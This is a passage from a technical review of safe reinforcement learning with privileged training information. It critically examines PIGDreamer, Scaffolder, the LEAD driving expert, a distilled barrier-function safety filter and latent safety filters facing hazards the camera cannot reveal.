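$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s^*\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(s^-)\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}(s^*)\,\|\,s^-\big).$$

Here $s^-$ is the camera state and $s^*$ the oracle state, both probability distributions, and $\mathrm{sg}$ holds a term fixed during the update. The first term moves the oracle state towards the camera state, and the second moves the camera state towards the oracle state. The published settings list weights of 0.1 and 0.5. If they apply in that order, the camera state moves more than the oracle state.

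The second term makes the camera model learn an average, much as a student trained by copying does, but it averages descriptions of the world instead of actions. Before the agent at the fork has looked, the camera state that best matches the oracle state gives a pit a probability of 0.2, the correct belief. The policy chooses its own action from that belief, so unlike the copying student, it can learn to look. Alignment therefore avoids the imitation gap in principle, although a real network's internal state may represent that belief poorly.

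The oracle state also has to reconstruct both the image and the privileged data. Other methods reconstruct the privileged data directly from the camera state, which Huang and colleagues argue works badly when the data contain too much that the camera cannot reveal.

The paper's text describes the reward and cost predictors as taking the oracle and privileged states as inputs, but its equations list the oracle and camera states.

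To train the policy, PIGDreamer starts from recorded situations and predicts what would happen over the next 15 decisions. After each action, both world models advance one step and the predictors output a reward and a cost. The critics estimate what follows the last predicted step.

The cost enters the policy's objective through a penalty. If $\Delta$ is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty and the multiplier's update are

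$$\Psi=\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\mu\Delta,$$

as long as $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ is not negative. The coefficient $\mu$ never decreases during training. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.1$, an estimated cost 4 above the limit gives a penalty of 2.8 and raises $\lambda$ to 0.9. If the estimate is 6 below the limit, $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ is negative, so $\lambda$ drops to zero and the penalty becomes constant. The policy then gets no further credit for being safer. The cost in this penalty comes from imagined runs, so if the cost predictor has not learned about a hazard, the penalty ignores it.

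### Against a copied teacher

Huang and colleagues trained every method for 4 million simulator steps, with three training runs per task. They evaluated each policy over ten episodes of 1,000 steps and set PIGDreamer's cost limit at 2. The table compares PIGDreamer with a distilled student, which learns by copying a policy that receives the privileged data. The last column gives PIGDreamer's cost from a separate comparison with older algorithms in the same paper. That comparison did not include PointGoal2.

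| Task | Student's reward | Student's cost | PIGDreamer's reward | PIGDreamer's cost | PIGDreamer's cost, separate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 6.59 | 4.54 | 11.61 | 1.31 | – |
| CarGoal1 | 11.74 | 3.08 | 17.37 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 10.21 | 3.47 | 10.99 | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| PointPush1 | 12.26 | 12.37 | 17.10 | 1.15 | 0.4 |
| PointButton1 | 6.77 | 11.12 | 5.97 | 2.01 | 12.5 |

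In the direct comparison, the student exceeded the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 6.9. PIGDreamer averaged 1.3 and exceeded the limit only on PointButton1, by 0.01. It also earned more reward on every task except PointButton1, where the student earned slightly more at over five times the cost. These results are consistent with the theory that a student copying its teacher loses the safety the teacher gained from information the student can't see. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation. But the comparison doesn't include the teacher's own cost, so it doesn't show how much of the student's cost came from copying and how much from the teacher's own behavior.

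The last column casts doubt on the result. On CarGoal1, RacecarGoal1 and PointButton1, PIGDreamer's cost in the separate comparison is four to six times its cost in the direct one, and higher than the student's each time. Its rewards also differ between the comparisons. On RacecarGoal1, it earns 10.99 in one and 18.2 in the other. The paper doesn't explain these differences. They might come from different versions of the method or different points in training, but this is a guess. If the higher costs are right, PIGDreamer was safer than the student on only one of the four tasks that appear in both comparisons.

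Another problem with the separate comparison is that the algorithms had different cost limits. Huang and colleagues compared the results of four older algorithms run with a limit of 25 to PIGDreamer's results with a limit of 2. Huang and colleagues conclude that PIGDreamer is much safer because it averaged a cost of 6.0, while the older algorithms averaged between 24.9 and 38.8. But a limit of 25 doesn't require an algorithm to reduce its cost to 6. Three of the older algorithms averaged no more than about 13% above their limit, while PIGDreamer averaged three times its own.

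### Guard: more reward, the same cost

On Guard, Huang and colleagues tested five methods on three tasks. Each entry gives the reward followed by the cost.

| Method | Ant, 8 hazards | Ant, 8 ghosts | Humanoid, 8 hazards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 2.54 / 1.00 | 10.67 / 0.93 | 0.34 / 10.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 |
| Distilled student | 1.32 / 10.52 | 0.50 / 1.02 | 1.41 / 24.07 | 1.08 / 11.87 |
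| Informed Dreamer | 1.32 / 0.03 | 10.09 / 2.54 | −1.60 / 10.72 | 3.27 / 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | 1.86 / 0.04 | 6.15 / 0.83 | 2.13 / 13.14 | 3.38 / 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | 14.18 / 0.92 | 15.76 / 2.28 | 2.09 / 10.56 | 10.68 / 4.59 |

The distilled student again did worst, with almost three times SafeDreamer's average cost and a quarter of its reward.

Huang and colleagues report that PIGDreamer improves performance on this benchmark by 136%, based on an average reward of 10.68, compared with 4.52 for SafeDreamer. Its average safety cost was also slightly higher, at 4.59 compared with 4.24. Nearly two thirds of the gain in reward came from one task, the four-legged robot among fixed hazards.

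PIGDreamer incurred a cost of 0.43 per unit of reward, less than half of SafeDreamer's 0.94. This can be read as a gain in safety, since a robot that reaches more goals has more chances to cross a hazard, but the constraint applies to total cost. With ghosts, SafeDreamer's cost was well under 2, while PIGDreamer earned 48% more reward and went over 2. On the humanoid task, no method got its cost below 10. The published averages include no measure of spread, so small differences such as 4.24 against 4.59 may be noise.

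On Guard, Scaffolder and Informed Dreamer both earned less reward on average than SafeDreamer, which had no privileged inputs beyond the labels. The same two methods had done better than SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, so adding privileged information to training did not reliably help. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents on Guard could not make up for what they didn't see.

### Alignment and critics

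PIGDreamer includes an ablation on Safety-Gymnasium that removes representation alignment but keeps the privileged critics and predictors. This reduced method did only marginally better than the version without privileged inputs, while the full method did much better.

The critics therefore contributed little here, although theory supports them most clearly and a privileged critic made a large difference in the thruster-fault experiment. A camera-only agent has a different problem. It must first work out from pixels where things are, and better estimates of future cost help it learn this only indirectly. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They did not test alignment without privileged critics, so the critics may still matter once the agent has a good internal state.

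PointButton1 is the exception that the PIGDreamer paper discusses most. PIGDreamer did no better there than SafeDreamer, and giving an agent the privileged data at deployment as well did not improve its performance. The paper concludes that the data hold no useful extra information in this task, which has moving objects.

Ghosts also move, and PIGDreamer earned far more reward than SafeDreamer among them, so movement alone cannot be the reason. The privileged data may have lacked something important, such as the gremlins' velocity. The inputs listed for a quadrotor task include each hazard's relative position but not its velocity, and if the same was true of PointButton1, the agent would have had to infer the gremlins' motion. The information may also have been useful, but the agent failed to learn how to use it.

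### Rival world models

*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Scaffolder. Like PIGDreamer, it trains one world model on the sensors the robot will keep and another on all the sensors available in training, and its critic receives the internal states of both. It also trains a second policy that sees everything. This policy collects half of the training data because it learns faster and reaches useful situations sooner. To avoid the imitation gap, the deployed policy never copies it. A version with safety constraints would need to track the two policies' costs separately. If the all-seeing policy was better at avoiding hazards, a designer who updated the multiplier from all the collected data would underestimate the deployed policy's cost.

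Scaffolder and PIGDreamer predict the future differently, which could matter for hidden hazards. In Scaffolder, the privileged model predicts the next state, a decoder turns that state into the image the robot's camera would receive, and the camera model takes that image as input. If the privileged state contains a pit, the predicted image shows it when the camera faces it. PIGDreamer skips this image step and runs the two models in parallel, linked only by the actions.

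At the fork, this could make looking appear almost useless. If the agent looks during an imagined run, the camera model generates a clear corridor 80% of the time, whether or not the privileged model contains a pit. The agent enters when the corridor seems clear, and in 20% of those cases the privileged model has a pit there. If the cost predictor uses the privileged state, as the paper's text says, looking has an imagined cost of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 instead of zero. With a penalty of 10 per unit of cost, looking would score 8.2 − 1.6 = 6.6 and blind entry 8, so the policy would learn not to look. Looking before the imagined run began would avoid this problem, because both models would start from the same recorded situation.

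Huang and colleagues compared Scaffolder's procedure with PIGDreamer's own inside PIGDreamer on three tasks, and neither was consistently safer. Scaffolder's procedure had the lower safety cost on PointGoal2, 0.41 against 0.73. PIGDreamer's had the lower cost on CarGoal1, 0.43 against 0.64, and on RacecarGoal1, 0.83 against 1.57. All six costs are below the limit. The robot does not have to search for a hazard before it moves in these tasks, so they are a weak test of the problem at the fork. Scaffolder's procedure is also slower. On Guard, Scaffolder as a whole took 69% longer to train than SafeDreamer, while PIGDreamer took 28% longer.

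Hu and colleagues tested Scaffolder on ten simulated robot tasks, including jumping hurdles without vision, turning a pen in a robotic hand and playing the piano. They measured success rate, the number of branches a simulated monkey swung between, or total reward, but not safety costs. The costs in the Guard table come from a version of Scaffolder to which Huang and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier.

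They did the same for Informed Dreamer, the method introduced with *Informed POMDP* (2023), whose formal problem has a reward but no cost. Informed Dreamer keeps a single world model, which learns to predict the next piece of privileged information from the history instead of the next observation, as an ordinary world model would. This adds about 10% to training time on Guard.

*Reinformed Dreamer*, published in July 2026, identifies a weakness in this approach. During training, the network that encodes each new observation never receives the privileged information that the model has to predict. If the observation reveals nothing about that information, the model can learn only its average, which can be misleading for a position. If a hazard is equally likely to be two metres to the left or two metres to the right, the average position is straight ahead, where there is no hazard. The paper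 points out that an average is enough for predicting reward, and the same holds for expected cost. But a policy that must decide where to steer needs information about both possible positions.

Reinformed Dreamer adds a second encoder that receives the privileged information and is used only during training. The world model learns to predict this encoder's output, and the encoder for ordinary observations learns to match that prediction. The deployable encoder thus learns from the privileged information indirectly, without a second world model. Over five training runs per task, Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both Informed Dreamer and ordinary Dreamer in all but four environments, and it matched or beat Scaffolder in most. Its training time was about 20% longer than ordinary Dreamer's, compared with 82% to 117% longer for Scaffolder.

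The environments included a mountain hike with only a noisy altitude reading, and robots that could sense their joint speeds but not their joint positions. The experiments measured only total reward, with no cost signal or cost limit, so they don't show whether the better predictions lead to fewer accidents.

### Critics that see every agent

Asymmetric critics are also commonly used to train several agents together. Each agent acts on its own observations, while a centralised critic normally receives information about all the agents. Examples include MAPPO and two related constrained algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO.

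Ji and colleagues ran MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO on eight tasks in which separate agents control different parts of one robot's body. The robot incurs a cost for moving too fast, and the cost limit was 25. MAPPO, which has no safety constraint, had costs from 102 to 981. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven tasks, often with a cost near zero, but its cost reached 60 on the eighth. MACPO met the limit on four tasks.

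These results show that constrained multi-agent training can reduce safety costs by a large factor. They provide little evidence of how much the critics' extra information helps, because Ji and colleagues did not vary what the critics received. The danger is also different, because it comes from the robot's own speed rather than from an object the agents have yet to discover.

### Seen and unseen hazards

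Many hazards in Safety-Gymnasium and Guard are visible to the camera for much of an episode, so a policy can reduce its cost by judging distance better or braking earlier, without becoming more careful about hazards it cannot see. Suppose a policy has a cost of 2, of which 1.8 comes from visible hazards and 0.2 from hazards it has never seen. If privileged training halves the cost from visible hazards but does not reduce the cost from unseen ones, the total still falls by 45%, to 1.1.

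In the quadrotor task, PIGDreamer's privileged inputs include the robot's own velocity, acceleration, rotation and tilt, along with its last three actions. Knowing how it is moving helps a camera-only robot steer around an obstacle in full view. The past actions aren't strictly privileged, because a deployed policy can keep a record of them. Huang and colleagues didn't report separate results for each input, so their experiments don't show whether the gains came from the hazards' positions or from better information about the robot's own motion. They call for more research on which kinds of privileged information help in which tasks.

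The simulator already has the data needed to separate these cases, since it tracks where the camera points and where each hazard is. It could sort every cost into three groups by whether the hazard was in view at the time, had been in view earlier in the episode, or had never been in view. Costs in the first group point to poor perception or control, and costs in the second to poor memory. Only the third group measures how the policy behaves when it has to act on a probability, as at the fork. A benchmark could also enlarge that group by placing hazards behind walls and giving the robot a way to check for them.

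It would also need many more episodes. Three training runs with ten evaluation episodes each give 30 episodes per task. Even if none of them contains a collision with an unseen hazard, the true rate could still be almost 10% per episode.

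## Driving and navigation tests: limiting the teacher to what the student can see

A designer can narrow the imitation gap by taking information away from the teacher. If the teacher reacts only to what the student can see, the student's observations contain the reason for every demonstrated action. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) manually limited the information available to an expert driver in CARLA, the simulator used in *Learning by cheating*. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a safety filter for a small wheeled robot, then tested the student on hardware. Neither study set a cost limit, but both measured collisions.

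### Three mismatches between expert and student

Nguyen and colleagues started from PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert that plans a path along the lane map, steers around parked obstacles and then picks a speed. It reads the exact position, size and motion of other road users from the simulator and brakes if it predicts a collision. The student, called TFv5, has only a camera and a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances). It learns by copying recordings of the expert.

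The first mismatch is visibility asymmetry. Suppose the expert brakes for a pedestrian who is hidden behind a parked van and about to step out. The recording shows only the car stopping on an ordinary street for no apparent reason. Nguyen and colleagues call this an "unexplained stop" in a poster. A student that copies such recordings learns an average. If the expert drives at 30 km/h in 99 recordings of similar streets and stops in one, a student that predicts the mean speed will pass every van at 29.7 km/h. That is far too fast to pass the van hiding the pedestrian, and the student cannot tell which van that is.

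Uncertainty asymmetry concerns people and vehicles that the student can see but whose motion it cannot measure exactly. Suppose the expert calculates that a crossing pedestrian will be half a metre clear of the car in three seconds, so it keeps driving and nobody gets hurt. A student that misjudges the pedestrian's speed by 0.2 metres per second will misplace the pedestrian by 0.6 metres after three seconds, which is more than the gap. Discarding recordings that contain collisions would not remove this example, because the expert did not hit anyone. The *LEAD* project page shows a student trained on such driving braking too late in clear conditions and hitting a pedestrian.

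Intent asymmetry means the expert knows more about the route than the student does. The expert follows a dense line of points, while the student gets only the next target point, which may be far away or in another lane. When the target was in the next lane, the student sometimes steered straight at it and ignored the traffic in between. The remedy here is to give the student more information.

### Restricting the expert

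Nguyen and colleagues call the new expert LEAD. The table lists its main changes, including details from the *Supplementary Material for LEAD*.

| Situation | PDM-Lite | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Road user outside the student's camera view | Brakes if it predicts a collision | Ignores them |
| Moving pedestrian in view | Brakes if it predicts a collision | Stops once enough pixels of the pedestrian are visible |
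| Oncoming traffic at an unprotected turn | Checks for collisions using exact sizes | Doubles each vehicle's length, width and height in the check |
| Rain, fog or darkness | Keeps its usual speed | Slows down |
| Junction with a blocked view, or a street lined with parked cars | Keeps its usual speed | Slows down in advance |

The last row matters most for hidden hazards. LEAD has no information about whether anyone is behind the van, but it slows down because the van blocks its view. The student can see the van too, so it can learn the same response.

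To judge how blocked a view is, the expert computes a score from the camera's depth data:

$$s_{\text{occ}}=\frac{q}{d_{\max}}\cdot\frac{|P_{\text{vis}}|}{|P|}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of valid points in the image, and $P_{\text{vis}}$ contains those that are at a relevant height and distance and belong to relevant kinds of object. The distance $q$ is a high quantile of these points' distances from the car, and $d_{\max}$ scales it to at most 1. The score falls as the view becomes more blocked.

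The slowdown is small, at most 1.75 metres per second with all the reductions combined. At a target speed of 30 km/h, the full reduction lowers the speed to 23.7 km/h and shortens the braking distance by about 38%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

Some of the other changes don't affect what the expert can see. According to the supplement, LEAD has a speed cap in urban junctions less than half PDM-Lite's, overtakes more slowly, and keeps a minimum distance to bicycles that is six times as large. The experiment therefore compares the old expert with one that is both less informed and more cautious, and it can't separate the two effects.

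The restriction also helps by giving the student examples of how to recover from mistakes, which a faultless expert never provides. An expert with less information sometimes makes the same mistakes as the student, such as pulling into a gap that is too small, and the recordings then show how it recovers.

### Driving scores before and after

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle, 0.65 for each static object and 0.7 for each red light run. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, while a car that stops after 60% of the route without an infraction scores 60. The score combines reward and safety violations in one number, so a higher score doesn't always mean fewer collisions.

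Nguyen and colleagues used two main benchmarks. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and each score is an average over three training runs.

| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Old expert and old student | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
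| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Radar | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger and more varied dataset | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Tuned controller | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| Final version, with a larger image network | 62.9 | 95.3 |

The second row is the cleanest test of the new expert, because the student's network and the amount of data stayed the same. The gain of 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 is well outside the variation between training runs. It accounts for a little over a quarter of the total improvement there, and for about an eighth on Bench2Drive. Long routes probably show the effect more clearly because their penalties multiply: a car that hits a pedestrian on each of two kilometres keeps only a quarter of its score. (The dataset and controller rows used a smaller image network, so the last three steps are harder to compare.)

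Infractions per 100 kilometres generally fell with each step, except for route deviations. These increased after the changes to the target points because the student no longer swerved back towards its target after leaving the route.

On Bench2Drive, the share of routes completed without an infraction rose from 67.3% for the old student to 86.8% for the final one, called TFv6. Its success rate on routes that test emergency braking rose from 83.3% to 91.7%, but on routes that test giving way it stayed at 40%. These comparisons include all the changes, so the gains can't be attributed to the expert alone. The published scores were obtained with three hand-written driving rules, one of which slowed the car for stop signs. Switching them off barely changed the scores on the two main benchmarks, and kesai-labs' *LEAD* code repository (2025) now leaves them off by default.

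The student is still far from safe on unfamiliar roads. On 20 routes averaging over 12 kilometres each, in a town absent from its training data, the new student had a distance-adjusted penalty factor of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the old student and 0.63 for PDM-Lite. The new student completed an average of 39.7% of each route, less than the old student's 50.2%.

Taking information away did not make the expert worse overall. On Bench2Drive, LEAD scored 96.8 to PDM-Lite's 97.0 and completed 96.6% of routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite. Less information alone is unlikely to have reduced infractions, so the extra caution probably did. On Longest6 v2, both experts scored 73, but LEAD completed only 93% of the route distance while PDM-Lite completed all of it. Fewer infractions must have offset the lower completion. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that better alignment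 doesn't require a less competent expert, which is true of the driving score but overlooks the drop in route completion.

They also acknowledge that the method needs tuning for each domain and that they tested it only with a rule-based expert. Deleting an input from a hand-written program is easy, but a neural network trained on the true state has no separate line of code for hidden pedestrians to remove.

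### A barrier around the robot

Yoo and colleagues limited a different kind of teacher, a safety filter that corrects a navigation policy's commands. The student is also a filter. It receives three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command, and learns to output the command the teacher would have chosen.

The teacher relies on a control barrier function, a number $h(\mathbf{x})$ that is zero or positive when the state $\mathbf{x}$ is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows a command $\mathbf{u}$ only if

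$$\dot h(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For example, suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall, must stay at least half a metre away, and can set its speed directly. Let $h$ be its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5, and let $\alpha=1$ per second. The robot may then drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is two metres from the wall and 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away. At half a metre, it must stop.

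Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal $\mathbf{u}^{\text{nom}}$:

$$\mathbf{u}^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{u}}\ \|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}^{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h_i(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\ge-\alpha\,h_i(\mathbf{x})\ \text{ for every obstacle } i.$$

The filter solves a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints that a computer can solve quickly. When the robot is one metre from the wall, the filter leaves a commanded speed of 0.3 metres per second unchanged but reduces a command of 0.8 to 0.5.

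The real robot controls its acceleration and turning rate, and a person may be walking across its path, so Yoo and colleagues use a barrier that depends on motion:

$$h=v_x+\lambda\,v_y^2+\mu.$$

Here $v_x$ is the relative velocity along the line between robot and obstacle, negative when they approach each other. $v_y$ is the sideways relative velocity, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive numbers that depend on the clearance. The robot may therefore approach a person slowly, or faster if the two are also moving sideways past each other.

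Under standard conditions, a controller that always satisfies the barrier inequality keeps the system in the safe set. This guarantee assumes correct values for every quantity in $h$, and it doesn't apply to a student network that imitates the filter from images.

### A teacher with a three-frame memory

The teacher accounts for the person only if they were in the camera's field of view in at least one of the student's three frames, although the simulator could give it the person's exact position and velocity at every moment. It takes the person's velocity from the most recent frame in which they were in view and extrapolates their position from there. For walls and furniture, it uses only the nearest surface in each direction within the field of view.

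The velocity estimate goes stale if the person speeds up or turns after leaving the view. The teacher therefore subtracts a margin from the barrier:

$$\tilde h=h-\beta\sigma_h,\qquad \sigma_h^2=\nabla_{\hat{\mathbf v}}h\;\Sigma\;(\nabla_{\hat{\mathbf v}}h)^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how wrong the estimated velocity $\hat{\mathbf v}$ may be, and the gradient $\nabla_{\hat{\mathbf v}}h$ converts that error into an error in $h$. The constant $\beta$ sets how cautious the filter is. If $h$ is 0.3, $\sigma_h$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 2, the adjusted barrier is −0.1 and the filter must intervene. The assumed error is larger along the person's direction of travel than across it, because people change pace more often than they turn sharply. As a result, the robot yields more readily to someone crossing its path without staying far away from everyone. Yoo and colleagues don't claim that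 the margin guarantees a particular collision probability, and they keep $\Sigma$ fixed so that the robot doesn't become too cautious when a person is out of sight for a long time.

The teacher could still act on information hidden from the student. The paper describes computing another label, for whether the person is in the field of view, from the person's position and the robot's pose, and doesn't mention checking for objects in between. If the teacher uses the same test, it counts a person behind a bookcase as seen, and the student is given a stop that nothing in its own view explains.

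### Why a student might ignore the camera

The proposed command is usually safe already, so the teacher returns it unchanged. As with rare pits, a student can match its teacher almost everywhere without learning about the danger. Here it can do so by copying the proposed command, and training would reward that well before the student had learned to recognise a person in an image.

Yoo and colleagues add a second task to prevent this. During training, an extra output predicts whether the person is in the field of view. It receives only the image features, not the speed or the proposed command, so it can succeed only if the image network learns to detect people. The filter's main output uses the same features. The extra task has a small weight of 0.05 in the loss, and its output isn't needed after training. No published comparison includes a student trained without the task, so its contribution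 is unknown.

The team also created more examples of intervention by having the teacher correct many alternative commands for each recorded situation, including extra ones near the boundary between safe and unsafe. This increased the data for each location from about 1.5 million examples to 12 million. The extra commands alone lowered the student's collision-free rate from 83.6% to 81.6%, but combining them with recordings from three navigation policies instead of one raised it to 86.1%.

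Yoo and colleagues discarded examples in which the quadratic program had no optimal solution. That can happen when no available command satisfies every constraint, for instance when a person is already too close. The student may therefore have trained on few examples of the most dangerous situations.

### Collisions in simulation and on the robot

The tests took place in photorealistic reconstructions of three real locations: a lobby, a library and an outdoor area. A robot had to reach a goal within 50 seconds while one person walked around. Yoo and colleagues ran 100 trials with each of three navigation policies in each location, so every row below summarises 900 trials. All figures are percentages.

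| Filter | Reached the goal | No collision | Hit the person | Hit a static obstacle | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 53.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| Teacher | 76.8 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
| Teacher without the margin | 74.6 | 87.4 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Student | 74.0 | 86.1 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| Student of the teacher without the margin | 73.6 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 9.2 |

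The student prevented most of the collisions that its teacher prevented. Without a filter, 47% of trials ended in a collision. The student reduced this to 13.9% and the teacher to 8.5%. One drawback was that about three times as many trials timed out with the student as without a filter.

The margin reduced the student's collisions with the person from 15.3% to 10.8%. Static collisions and timeouts rose slightly, but the collision-free rate improved by 3.3 points. The student never receives the margin as a number, so it must have learned the more cautious behaviour from what it saw.

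Two earlier camera-based filters did worse, with average collision-free rates of 72.7% and 66.4%, even though they received the person's true position during the tests. Both assume a static scene and ignore the person's velocity. Three frames that reveal motion apparently helped more than an exact position in avoiding a moving hazard, although errors in the older filters' 3D models of the scene also contributed to their lower rates.

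In the hardware tests, the filter ran on a wheeled robot's onboard computer and took about 9 milliseconds per decision. Five people who did not appear in the training data served as moving obstacles. The robot ran 180 episodes, ten for each combination of location, policy and filter setting (on or off). The following counts are totals from those episodes.

| Outcome on the real robot | No filter (90 episodes) | Student filter (90 episodes) |
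|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Hit a static obstacle | 22 | 9 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

The collision-free rate rose from 43% to 79%. Ten episodes are too few to compare individual policies or locations, since a difference of 20 percentage points means only two episodes. The pooled improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the filter still allowed a collision in about one episode in five. Each location had its own student, trained in a reconstruction of that location, so the trials don't test the filter in a new building.

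### What a limited teacher gives up

Restricting the teacher's view removes actions based on information the student lacks, but it doesn't ensure that the teacher takes the right actions instead. At the fork, a teacher that can't see the pit and has no rule about unseen pits would enter every time. Its student could copy it perfectly, so the imitation gap would be zero, but both would enter even when there was a pit.

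The filter's teacher has this weakness because a person who appears in none of the three frames adds no constraint, so the robot may approach a blind corner as fast as the walls alone allow. The teacher also omits a person who left the view just before the oldest frame, although a student with a longer memory could still track them.

LEAD's expert has a rule for slowing down for unseen hazards, but a designer chose how much it slows. It slows by the same amount whether pedestrians step out from behind one van in ten or one in ten thousand. The simulator could supply that frequency, and a policy trained on cost labels can learn it, but a student that only copies a restricted expert learns whatever risk the designer assumed.

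The size of the loss is unknown. Yoo and colleagues published no results for a teacher that could access the person's true state, or for a student trained by one, so their experiments show that a restricted teacher can work but not that the restriction helped. LEAD compares a restricted expert with an unrestricted one, but the restricted expert is also more cautious, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

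Neither study tested whether the student learned to slow down where a hazard might be hidden. A direct test in CARLA would send two students, one trained on each expert, past the same parked vans with no pedestrian present and compare their speeds. The closest published result comes from Fail2Drive, a benchmark that changes familiar driving situations in controlled ways. In a scenario called PedestrianOtherBlocker, whose name suggests a pedestrian emerging from behind an unfamiliar object, TFv6's combined measure of driving score and success rate fell only from 91.2 to 86.6. With pedestrians walking along the road, it fell from 93.2 to 50.5. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the old student's results for these scenarios. A student could also do well in PedestrianOtherBlocker by braking hard once the pedestrian appears, without slowing down beforehand.

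The navigation trials record collisions with the person but not whether the person had been in view. As described, neither teacher moves just to get a better view of a blind spot, so a student that only copies its teacher has no example of this to learn from.

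## Robot experiments with hazards the camera cannot reveal

A pan of wax can look the same at a safe temperature and at a dangerous one, and an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025; later retitled *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*) tests whether a safety filter can prevent overheating and spills when a robot arm handles these objects. The privileged signal comes from an extra sensor used while training on real-world recordings, not from a simulator's true state. The study is still relevant to hidden hazards because one of its filters learns from thermal images and then runs without them. Training and testing also use the same hardware, so differences between simulator and reality cannot explain a failure.

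They distinguish estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the situation is already unsafe, as when wax passes its temperature limit without a visible change. In a prediction gap, the camera shows the failure once it happens but gives no warning, as when rice is hidden in an opaque bottle until it spills onto a table. The pit at the fork and the pedestrian behind the van are also prediction gaps, since a fall or a collision is obvious afterwards.

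### How a latent safety filter decides

A latent safety filter works on a world model's compressed internal state $z$, called the latent state, instead of measured positions and speeds. Designers use such filters for failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each observation shows whether a failure has occurred, so a person can label the images. Kim's team dropped that assumption.

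In the wax task, a classifier first assigns each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state. With $\gamma$ close to 1, $V$ is roughly the worst margin the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe. The same training produces a fallback policy, which tries to keep that worst margin high. On the robot, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If its value is above 0.3, the robot carries out the action, and otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

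The margin is more like a yes-or-no label than a probability. The classifier's loss gives the safe frames and the failed frames equal total weight, so the best fit marks a latent state as safe if it makes up a larger share of the safe frames than of the failed ones. Suppose one camera view accounts for 10% of safe frames and 8% of failed ones, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each. A robot with that view has a 44% chance of having already failed, yet the classifier marks it safe. A critic trained on cost labels would have learned to predict that 44% probability.

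### A vehicle with hidden heat

In the paper's appendix, Kim and colleagues test what such a filter can learn when the danger isn't visible to an ordinary camera. A simulated vehicle heats up inside a circular hot region and cools twice as fast outside it. It fails when its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A thermal camera shows the heat directly, but in the ordinary camera's images the vehicle looks burnt only after leaving the hot region. They recorded 4,000 runs of random driving with both cameras, then trained one filter on the ordinary images and another on images from both cameras.

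The vehicle started inside the hot region, cool and stationary. The filter with both cameras accelerated it out before it overheated, while the filter with only the ordinary camera kept it there. In the second filter's world model, a vehicle that stays never looks burnt, so staying has a higher value than leaving. The project page for *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes this as preventing the sight of failure instead of the failure itself.

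This behaviour was hard to foresee from the usual prediction scores. When predicting 16 steps ahead, each world model called an unsafe outcome safe in 1.2% of cases. They differed in their false alarm rates, which were 8.9% for the ordinary-camera model and 3.5% for the other. The scores probably missed the problem because random driving seldom leaves a vehicle parked on the hot region until it overheats, so the test contained few such cases. The fallback policy, however, searches for whatever the model rates as safest, which leads it to situations the model wrongly rates as safe.

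The wax experiment gives a success rate over repeated trials and includes a filter that learns from thermal images but runs on the ordinary camera alone. The appendix describes the driving behaviour but has neither a success rate nor such a filter.

### Lifting a pan of wax

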